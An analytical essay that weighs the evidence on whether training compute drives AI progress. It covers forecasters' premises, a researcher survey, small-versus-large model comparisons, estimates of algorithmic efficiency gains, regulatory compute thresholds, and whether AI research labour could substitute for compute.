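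The forecasters belong to the same circle. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei, who had started OpenAI's record of training compute, and Paul Christiano, though she warns that her conclusions are her own. Davidson thanks Cotra and Karnofsky for feedback, and Sevilla and others at Epoch AI for programming his model. Such ties are normal in a small field and don't make the premise wrong. But the five reports' agreement that compute is the thing to watch may reflect a single judgement, so the measurements behind them deserve more weight than the agreement.

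### What would count as a reason to revise

An author who states the premise can also say where it might fail, as Barnett does for robotics. Models trained in simulation may work poorly in the physical world, in which case a shortage of real training data could hold robots back more than a shortage of compute. He says that researchers have rarely measured this gap between simulation and the physical world, and that until they understand it better, nobody can say with much confidence which tasks data will limit. A good measurement would therefore change his view of at least part of the economy.

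Davidson's assumptions are clear enough, but AI capability is hard to measure, so it would be difficult to discover that they were wrong in time to act. He admits that most of his measures of capability, such as the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, are "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". He also reports effects on GDP, which statisticians do measure, but he notes that these may appear long after AI systems have acquired dangerous capabilities.

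Lawmakers face the problem whenever they review a threshold. Both the EU and California have provided for such reviews, but whether an official should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. Suppose a threshold is set at 10²⁶ operations and, over the next three years, better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given ability every year. An official who wants to catch a fixed dangerous ability should lower the threshold to about 1.3 × 10²⁵. An official who wants to catch only the leading models should raise it in line with the largest training runs, to about 1.3 × 10²⁸ if those grow fivefold a year. An official who mainly wants to spare small companies should keep the cost of reaching the threshold constant, which means raising it to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ if chips deliver 49% more computation for the money each year. The highest of these thresholds is a thousand times the lowest.

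## The case that compute is not the decisive input

If better algorithms can every year halve the compute that an ability requires, people who count operations may be measuring the wrong input. Several critics think so, though they dispute different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the timing claim, a CSET survey casts doubt on the driver claim, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the proxy claim. Sutton has questioned whether language models are an example of his lesson.

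### No fixed requirement to extrapolate to

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters, ending with Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. An early one is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. He had estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and from past trends that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his estimate, but strong AI did not arrive around 2010.

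Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things, of which Moravec knew one. Let H(t) be the compute available at time t, K(t) what researchers know by then about making AI, and R(K) the compute that people with that knowledge would need. (The notation is not his.) AI becomes possible when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can plot the growth of available computing power, but they have no graph of how knowledge about building AI will grow, and nobody knows how the computing power AI requires depends on that knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks either gap alone is enough to ruin the forecast, however carefully someone has studied chips or retinas.

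He thinks the brain shows only how much computation one very alien method needed, so it doesn't determine R. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another, and it is much easier to imitate parallel work with fast sequential steps than the reverse. He is therefore confident that people who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses, though people who understand it poorly might need vastly more.

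Yudkowsky also offers an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to help. People know much less about how each uses computation, and he thinks they mistake this ignorance for a reason to expect similar amounts. The analogy is a little unfair, since scaling laws relate a network's error to the operations used in training, regardless of how much power the chips draw. But those laws describe existing networks and don't show that a brain's operations are equivalent to a network's.

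Cotra's model allows for growing knowledge by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't fit the past. At roughly that rate, AI methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. Yet in 2006 researchers could barely train a network more than a few layers deep. The same rate implies that pre-2017 methods could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute, which Yudkowsky also finds implausible.

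In the dialogue he leaves Open Philanthropy's answer to this test blank because he couldn't predict it. One possible answer is that the halving rate describes how quickly the compute needed falls for tasks that existing methods can already do, such as matching AlexNet, and was never meant to cover tasks that became possible only with a new method. This answer defends the measurement but not its use in the forecast, because transformative AI may well be possible only with a new method.

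His example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, bears directly on the bitter lesson. The winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. The contestants already relied on learning from large amounts of data, and Yudkowsky says early advocates of such statistical methods held Sutton's view before Sutton named it. But the contestants had no standard way to use far more computation to get better results. Someone who fully accepted the method claim in 2007 would still not have known which method would make good use of more compute, or when researchers would get it to work. This seems to me a stronger argument against the timing claim than the 20-watt argument, because it doesn't depend on biology.

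Karnofsky accepts much of this. He doubts that anyone will create transformative AI through one giant run of blind trial and error, as in Cotra's model, but he defends the model as a way to bound the date. If the brute-force method would work at all, the year when it becomes affordable is a late estimate, since developers will use any cheaper method they find first. He says the model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature and so can be used to predict a particular figure.

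From these bounds and informal judgement, Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks. They would also have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles, and Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if they hadn't succeeded. He would usually translate that phrase as 60% to 65%, but he lowers the figure to 50% here because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

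The main question is whether the brute-force method would work. In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the day, would stop improving not far above GPT-3, at about the level he expected GPT-4 to reach. Karnofsky thinks that something fairly close to that design would be a strong contender. GPT-4.5 is evidence for Karnofsky's view, since it performed as well as expected given its extra compute. But many of the later gains came from new training methods for reasoning, and no one is known to have trained a model of the size Cotra had in mind.

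A bound of this kind is also one-sided, because it gives a reason to expect transformative AI by a certain date but no reason to rule it out earlier. Karnofsky nonetheless finds it hard to sympathise with anyone who puts the chance by 2036 above 50%. He relies on other arguments for this: long tasks may take too much compute, 15 years may be too short to assemble the training data, and he sees no particular reason to expect a completely different method in that time. Yudkowsky would dispute the last of these, on the grounds that outsiders rarely see such methods coming. The bounding argument is least informative about the next 10 to 20 years, the period Open Philanthropy had asked about.

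Yudkowsky partly concedes a gap in his own position. He tells Open Philanthropy both that its date is too late and that its calculation provides almost no information about dates. His imaginary opponents reply that he has to choose. If the brute-force method works, their date is a soft upper limit, and if it doesn't, the date might be too early. He grants "some justice to that" and separates the two claims, saying that the biological estimate is uninformative and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons. He offers few numbers. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reports that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

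Compute still matters. On Yudkowsky's account, the hardware available rises and the hardware required falls until the two meet, so more chips bring forward the date when they meet. A government could delay that date by withholding chips, but it couldn't calculate by how long.

### What AI researchers say they lack

Compute could also matter less than its advocates think if people or data run short first. CSET tested this by asking researchers. *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser et al., 2023) reported the results, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) presented them again at an academic conference.

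The survey's contact list included 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, plus 3,894 people in industry found through LinkedIn. The main survey went out in June 2022 and received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed it, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

The researchers asked each respondent about the project that had contributed most to their field. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were rated very or extremely important to its success by 90% of respondents, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first spend the money on data. Respondents also said they rejected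 or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked compute.

Responses to CSET's questions about progress in the field as a whole were weaker evidence against the claim that compute drives progress. The table shows the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress over the past decade, or would over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
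|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

The same people who wanted to hire staff also put compute first among the causes of past progress. These views are compatible because a few projects with enormous amounts of compute could have driven the field while most researchers worked on problems that needed little.

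The question about a doubled budget comes closest to showing which input is scarce, because respondents say what they would buy more of. But their answers still depend on what they already have. Among academics, 82% used on-premises hardware, which may cost a project nothing, so they would naturally spend new money on people. Respondents also choose projects that suit their resources. One wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Someone who does this reports no shortage of compute, even though a shortage has shaped their work.

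The survey is weak evidence about frontier laboratories. Only 84 respondents worked for companies with more than 500 employees. The highest option for a project's compute use was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", and so few respondents were near the top of the scale that Gelles and colleagues merged this option with the band below. On Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, 500,000 hours at 30% utilisation comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly half the compute used to train GPT-3 and less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it.

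Musser drew a different lesson from the same gap in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, an article for The Hill. He pointed out that language models made up about 75% of the latest 25 systems in a database of notable models, though a far smaller share of AI researchers work on them. He thought policymakers should serve the whole field and not "a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible advice for a research budget, but compute-based forecasts and legal thresholds are mostly about those language models, and Gelles and colleagues concede that compute constrains progress on them.

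CSET's conclusion that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" is therefore better supported than the broader idea that talent matters more. Restricting chips may slow some kinds of AI research and hardly affect others. In *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?*, its announcement of a talk by Musser in May 2023, CSET also said that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing, but Epoch AI's later data don't support this.

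Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 is better evidence that people and data can run short at the frontier. According to Epoch, OpenAI lacked the time to run the experiments and prepare the data for a larger model. That is only one case, and the shortage may have lasted only months. The supply of text is a longer-term problem. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 could pre-train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, this model would need about 115 trillion tokens, nearly eight times the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. Generated data could make up some of the difference.

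### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker, who led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between language models' training compute and their performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She had applied a similar argument to regulation in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

Hooker's best-known evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, recounts two of her examples. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B, from her own laboratory, beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that such results form a systematic trend.

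Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, though. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so the 6 × N × D rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon is more than 22 times as large but took only about five times the compute. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Llama 3 8B. It had about two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, so its poor performance mostly reflects the bad advice that developers followed before 2022.

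That explanation doesn't apply to Falcon, which was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, and came out only about seven months before Llama 3. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put the weaker model first, because it used five times as much. This is good evidence against using compute to compare individual models from different developers.

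Whether the link between compute and performance is weakening is another matter. Suppose that A measures the efficiency of the best available methods, so that the scaling law found by Kaplan and colleagues becomes

L ≈ (C₀ / (A × C))^0.05

As A rises, a small new model can beat a large old one, but ten times the compute still lowers the loss by 11%. To show that the link between compute and performance has weakened, a study would have to compare models of about the same date, made with similar methods, and find that extra compute now improves performance less. Two years of leaderboard entries can't distinguish a weaker link from better methods, because the methods were improving throughout. Some developers may also have tuned their small models to the tests.

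Hooker also argues, independently of these comparisons, that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance on actual tasks, as Dubach reports it. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a literature survey that supports her, finding that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that those based on small models are unreliable. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, calls the benefit of more compute "obviously true at some level" but says that getting it is less simple than people assume. By its own account, the essay rests largely on tacit experience.

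Even where the scaling law holds, the returns to compute are poor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* observes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most areas of life, people who needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would conclude that their approach was failing. With an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by about 19%, a return that is tolerable only while budgets keep multiplying.

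Defenders of scaling answer that the recent pause in pre-training growth has temporary causes. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that "pre-training isn't dead", and gives two such causes. Even the richest companies need time to build large enough data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, so developers used those first. The second explanation partly supports Hooker, since a new method made GPT-5 better than a larger model. But if it is right, developers should return to larger runs once the gains from such methods run out, whereas she expects the returns to scale to keep falling.

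Dubach also reports that frontier laboratories are adding classical symbolic tools, which run on ordinary processors. People write these tools by hand, but a model still has to learn when to call a calculator or proof checker and what to do with the result. The tool would be much less useful without that learning, so adding it is less of a retreat from the bitter lesson than it might seem.

### Sutton on language models

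In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether large language models are an instance of the bitter lesson. He granted that they use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and is surpassed.

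For example, DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on records of human Go games, which gave it a quick start, but AlphaGo Zero did better without them.

Sutton's 2019 essay can support either view of whether language models follow the bitter lesson. It warns against building in what people have already discovered, and a model trained on much of the internet contains little else. But it criticizes researchers who wrote their own understanding of a problem into a program, and no one writes a language model's knowledge of grammar or geography by hand. Two of the essay's success stories, speech recognition and computer vision, also relied on recordings and images that people had produced and often labelled. If learning from human data disqualifies language models, it seems to disqualify those examples too.

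Patel replied that imitation and learning from experience complement each other. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which is finite but may be needed to reach the next source of energy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pre-training a crude substitute for evolution, since animals don't start learning from nothing either. Developers have begun to train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This gives the models some of the experience that Sutton wants, though he also wants systems to keep learning while people use them.

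Sutton's doubts about language models make it harder to cite him in support of scaling them. Barnett lists both AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 as systems that only became possible once computing was cheap, but on Sutton's present view only AlphaGo Zero clearly illustrates the bitter lesson. Sastry and colleagues call scaling laws a way of quantifying the lesson, but laws measured on language models don't quantify it if language models aren't an instance of it.

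Those laws remain evidence about language models whatever Sutton thinks of them, but the authors can no longer rely on his reason for expecting the improvement to continue. A method that learns from its own experience can use more compute to generate more experience, while a method that learns from human writing eventually runs out of writing.

If Sutton is right about what comes next, developers might need even more compute to generate that experience. But forecasters couldn't use scaling laws for text prediction to work out how much. They would again face Yudkowsky's problem of estimating the requirements of a method that nobody has built yet.

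## How much of AI progress compute explains

The researchers in CSET's survey ranked compute first among the causes of past progress, but this was their opinion. Testing the claim that compute drives progress requires measuring how much progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms and data. One approach is to see how closely performance has followed compute over time. Another is to estimate how much compute each improvement in method saves, so that the effects of better algorithms and more compute can be compared in the same unit.

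### Computing power in chess, Go and three other fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) examined how closely performance followed compute. They collected records from five fields and, for each field, fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
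|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts | 18–22 for each forecast length | error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | success rate of wells 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

Elo points measure playing strength. In all five fields, steady improvement took exponential growth in compute, much as it does in the scaling laws for language models.

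Compute is the only explanatory variable in these regressions, so the last column doesn't show how much of the progress compute caused, even though it appears to strongly support the driver claim. If algorithms and compute had both improved at perfectly steady rates, a line based on compute alone would fit perfectly, but it would also include the effect of better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

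They argue that more compute causes better performance, and point to tests that engineers run. For example, a weather agency can let a forecast that normally takes an hour to compute run for two, and see whether doubling the compute makes it more accurate. Organisations also kept paying more for computers, which they probably wouldn't have done if the extra power were useless. This is good evidence that compute helps, but algorithms could still have helped as much.

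When IBM's engineers planned the chess computer Deep Blue, they expected each tenfold increase in its speed to add about 200 Elo points. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, which would add 28 points a year at the engineers' rate. Programs improved by 37.6 points a year, so by this rough estimate faster hardware would account for about three-quarters of the gain. That average covers six decades, and algorithms became more important later on. Thompson and colleagues cite a study according to which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop processor. Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to reach that level a few years later.

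### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, included algorithms in the equation. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers, or they themselves, had tested them on one of three standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. Then they replaced both with effective quantities that grow as methods improve:

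N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If a model from 2020 has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same size and amount of data would have had, then in the formula a and b, the rates of algorithmic progress, account for the difference.

Their preferred version of the formula implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar median halving time but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

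At these rates, algorithms would have become 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to lower loss using *Shapley values*, a technique from game theory. A factor's Shapley value is the average difference that adding it makes, taken over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, compute contributed 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms 5% to 40%.

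Compute's share also grew. Bigger models and more data produced 59% of the improvement between a typical network of 2012 and one of 2016, and 87% of the improvement between an early transformer of 2018 and Gopher in 2021. This evidence supports the driver claim, at least for predicting text.

The 22,000-fold figure is less certain than the decomposition might suggest. Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving even half that large between any two actual models. Compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the formula doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. The formula also leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, including the reasoning methods that later made GPT-5 better than a larger model.

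### Faster estimates from newer models

By 2025, the best models had nearly perfect scores on many older benchmarks, so researchers needed another way to compare models across years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model is assigned a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Models of very different capability can then be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

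They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

capability = k × ln F + b

where k is what extra compute adds and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

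e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate depends heavily on k. The first Llama generation gives a factor of 5, the second gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. When the researchers followed the models with the best algorithms for their date, regardless of capability, their central estimate was 9.

MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from AI, published a much higher figure in the same month. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of its governance team combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines implies that the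 compute needed to reach a given score fell 57-fold a year, while the median line implies a 16-fold fall. Individual lines range from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year.

Rohin Shah, who helped develop the Rosetta Stone scale, objected in the comments that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and still got 44-fold, with the median unchanged, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still thought the figure was too high, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Scher's own best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

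His estimate is higher mainly because he measures *catch-up*, or how quickly the compute needed to repeat an achievement falls after the first success. The driver claim is about the frontier, so it depends on how much the best models would have improved if compute had stayed the same. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model. Suppose that one company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and another matches it by training a small model on its outputs with 10²⁴ FLOP. Catch-up progress is then a factor of 100, but part of that reduction comes from the leader's compute, which the follower's total leaves out.

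The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to have been distilled in this way. Scher reasonably includes them because he wants to know how soon others can match a given model. But his rate is unsuitable for calculating how much compute contributed at the frontier, because it would count some of the benefit of the leader's compute as algorithmic progress.

### Dividing the growth

Effective compute is a product, so logarithms turn its growth into a sum. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of a, then

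compute's share = log g / (log g + log a)

The table uses Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in the training compute of frontier language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes the fourfold estimate, a guess Amodei made in 2025. The tenfold estimate is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews the evidence and also tries to allow for post-training.

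| Annual gain in efficiency | Source | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 59% |
| 4 times | Amodei | 54% |
| 6 times | Rosetta Stone scale | 47% |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 41% |

Whether compute contributed more than half therefore depends on which estimate one trusts. The uncertainty within each estimate is larger than the differences between them. Epoch AI gives an 80% probability that the gain was between twofold and fiftyfold, so compute's share could be from 70% to 29%. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes an even split, which is as defensible as any of these figures.

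Another problem with the estimates is that the 2024 model treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that actual growth might be as much as nine times slower. The researcher who wrote Epoch AI's review, and who also worked on the 2024 model, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that efficiency improves several-fold each year, because different methods agree on that much. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, which suggests a gain of two to five times a year.

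Cheaper chips, the mechanism Sutton cites, account for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute. They therefore account for about 12% of the growth in effective compute if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and about 10% if it rises sixfold.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

The calculation so far assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began to doubt this while looking for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, removed later improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Individually, most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half.

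The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the older *LSTM* design, which processes text one token at a time, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even after allowing for innovations they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, all the innovations together gave a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the corrected split between model size and data found by Hoffmann and colleagues contributed a factor of 3.7. These two changes account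 for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both matter more in larger training runs.

Algorithmic innovations vary in how much they improve training. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale to the transformer, but no training gain to multi-query attention, a later change to the transformer.

An advantage that grows with scale can look like a stream of new ideas. Epoch AI reads the transformer's gain over the LSTM from the experiments as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain follows a power law through those two points, its exponent is about 0.42, and five times the compute multiplies the gain by

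5^0.42 ≈ 2

Suppose researchers had adopted the transformer, stopped inventing new algorithms, and bought five times as much compute every year. An analyst would see algorithmic efficiency double annually when comparing their models with LSTMs, but no algorithmic progress when comparing them with the first transformers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm one chooses as the reference.

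The same readings show why there is no single right way to split AI progress between compute and algorithms. The table gives effective compute as a multiple of an LSTM's at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Design | Trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP | Trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 30 |
| Transformer | 6.3 | 780 |

Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer multiplies effective compute by 780. If one adds the compute first, it contributes a factor of 30, which is 51% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If one switches to the transformer first, compute contributes a factor of about 124, or 72%. A Shapley calculation averages the two shares, giving 62%. That average divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't describe what would have happened if either cause had been absent.

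These results come from very small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and the transformer's advantage might stop growing within that range. Ho and colleagues had tested versions of their 2024 formula in which the benefit of scale changes over time. These predicted unseen models about as well as the simpler version, but no better, though the data may be too noisy to show such a change.

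Scale dependence also leaves much of the recent speed of progress unexplained. Epoch AI calculates that the experiments imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, well below its best guess of tenfold. A tenfold annual gain would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, although the two designs are fairly similar. Better data probably explains a good part of the difference. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay specialist firms for more. One of those firms, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue.

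### Whether this rescues the driver claim

If the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, then compute explains more of the progress than the simple split implies. A researcher who kept to small models would have gained less than 100-fold from a decade of new ideas, while the leading laboratories gained thousands-fold. Compute also helps researchers find new algorithms, as Barnett argues, because they need it to run experiments. Some of those experiments have to be large, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5.

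But without the transformer, the same growth in compute would also have produced much less progress. The evidence supports the claim that most of the progress required both growth in compute and a few algorithms. It can't show that either was the main cause, because their effects multiply.

The split between compute and algorithms means even less for abilities that older methods could not reach. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI paper that reported the 44-fold saving in compute on matching AlexNet, suggests that this figure might greatly understate progress because it leaves out the work that first made an ability possible. An older method might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to do the same thing, and an analyst who included that amount could make the contribution of algorithms almost as large as they liked.

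Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), give an extreme example of how the usual accounting can go wrong. Let T be training compute and A the quality of algorithms, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

If algorithmic quality (A) is always larger than compute (T), capability equals T², so multiplying compute by five multiplies capability by 25. Analysts usually divide the gain in capability by the gain in compute, which would lead them to conclude that algorithms also improved fivefold and to credit each with half the progress. But if compute stopped growing, capability would stop growing too, however much the algorithms improved.

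A defender of the driver claim could use such a model to dismiss any algorithmic gain as one that might have depended on compute. To keep the claim testable, its defenders have to say what would happen if compute stopped growing, and there is some evidence on this. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the Rosetta Stone scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier normally takes about a year to gain that much, but OpenAI did it in less than six months, very probably with less training compute. Epoch AI also finds that capabilities rose over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is a likelier explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

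The driver claim therefore fails over short periods if it counts only the compute of the final training run. A broader version that counts all development compute is compatible with GPT-5, but it could still fail if a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips kept improving its models at the usual rate. Epoch AI suggests repeating the removal tests with much larger models, which would show directly whether the transformer's advantage keeps growing.

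### Whether research labour can replace compute

AI systems have begun to contribute to AI research. AlphaEvolve, an agent built by Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. If such systems could do everything a human researcher does, laboratories would have far more research labour but, for a while, no more chips. Some people expect this to cause a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems find better algorithms that make the systems smarter or more numerous, and progress keeps accelerating. The outcome depends heavily on how well research labour can substitute for compute.

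Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory responds by using σ% more compute per researcher, its elasticity is σ. A common formula, the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function, then gives research output from compute K and labour L. With equal weights it is

F = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

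Suppose K and L both start at 1, and automation raises L to 100 while K stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, so a hundred times the labour doesn't quite double the research. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which gives 10.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
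| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 35 | unlimited |
| perfect substitution | 50.5 | unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a given amount of compute limits output no matter how much labour is added. That limit is low at an elasticity of 0.5 but fairly high at 0.8, so "compute is a bottleneck" can describe either a tight constraint or a fairly loose one.

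*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It compares each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. The baseline estimate is 2.58, which implies that labour is a good substitute for compute.

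Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the frontier model. Such experiments take more compute each year as models grow, so a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them. When they measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. In the equal-weight example, the earlier estimate implies 35 times the research output, while this one implies no increase.

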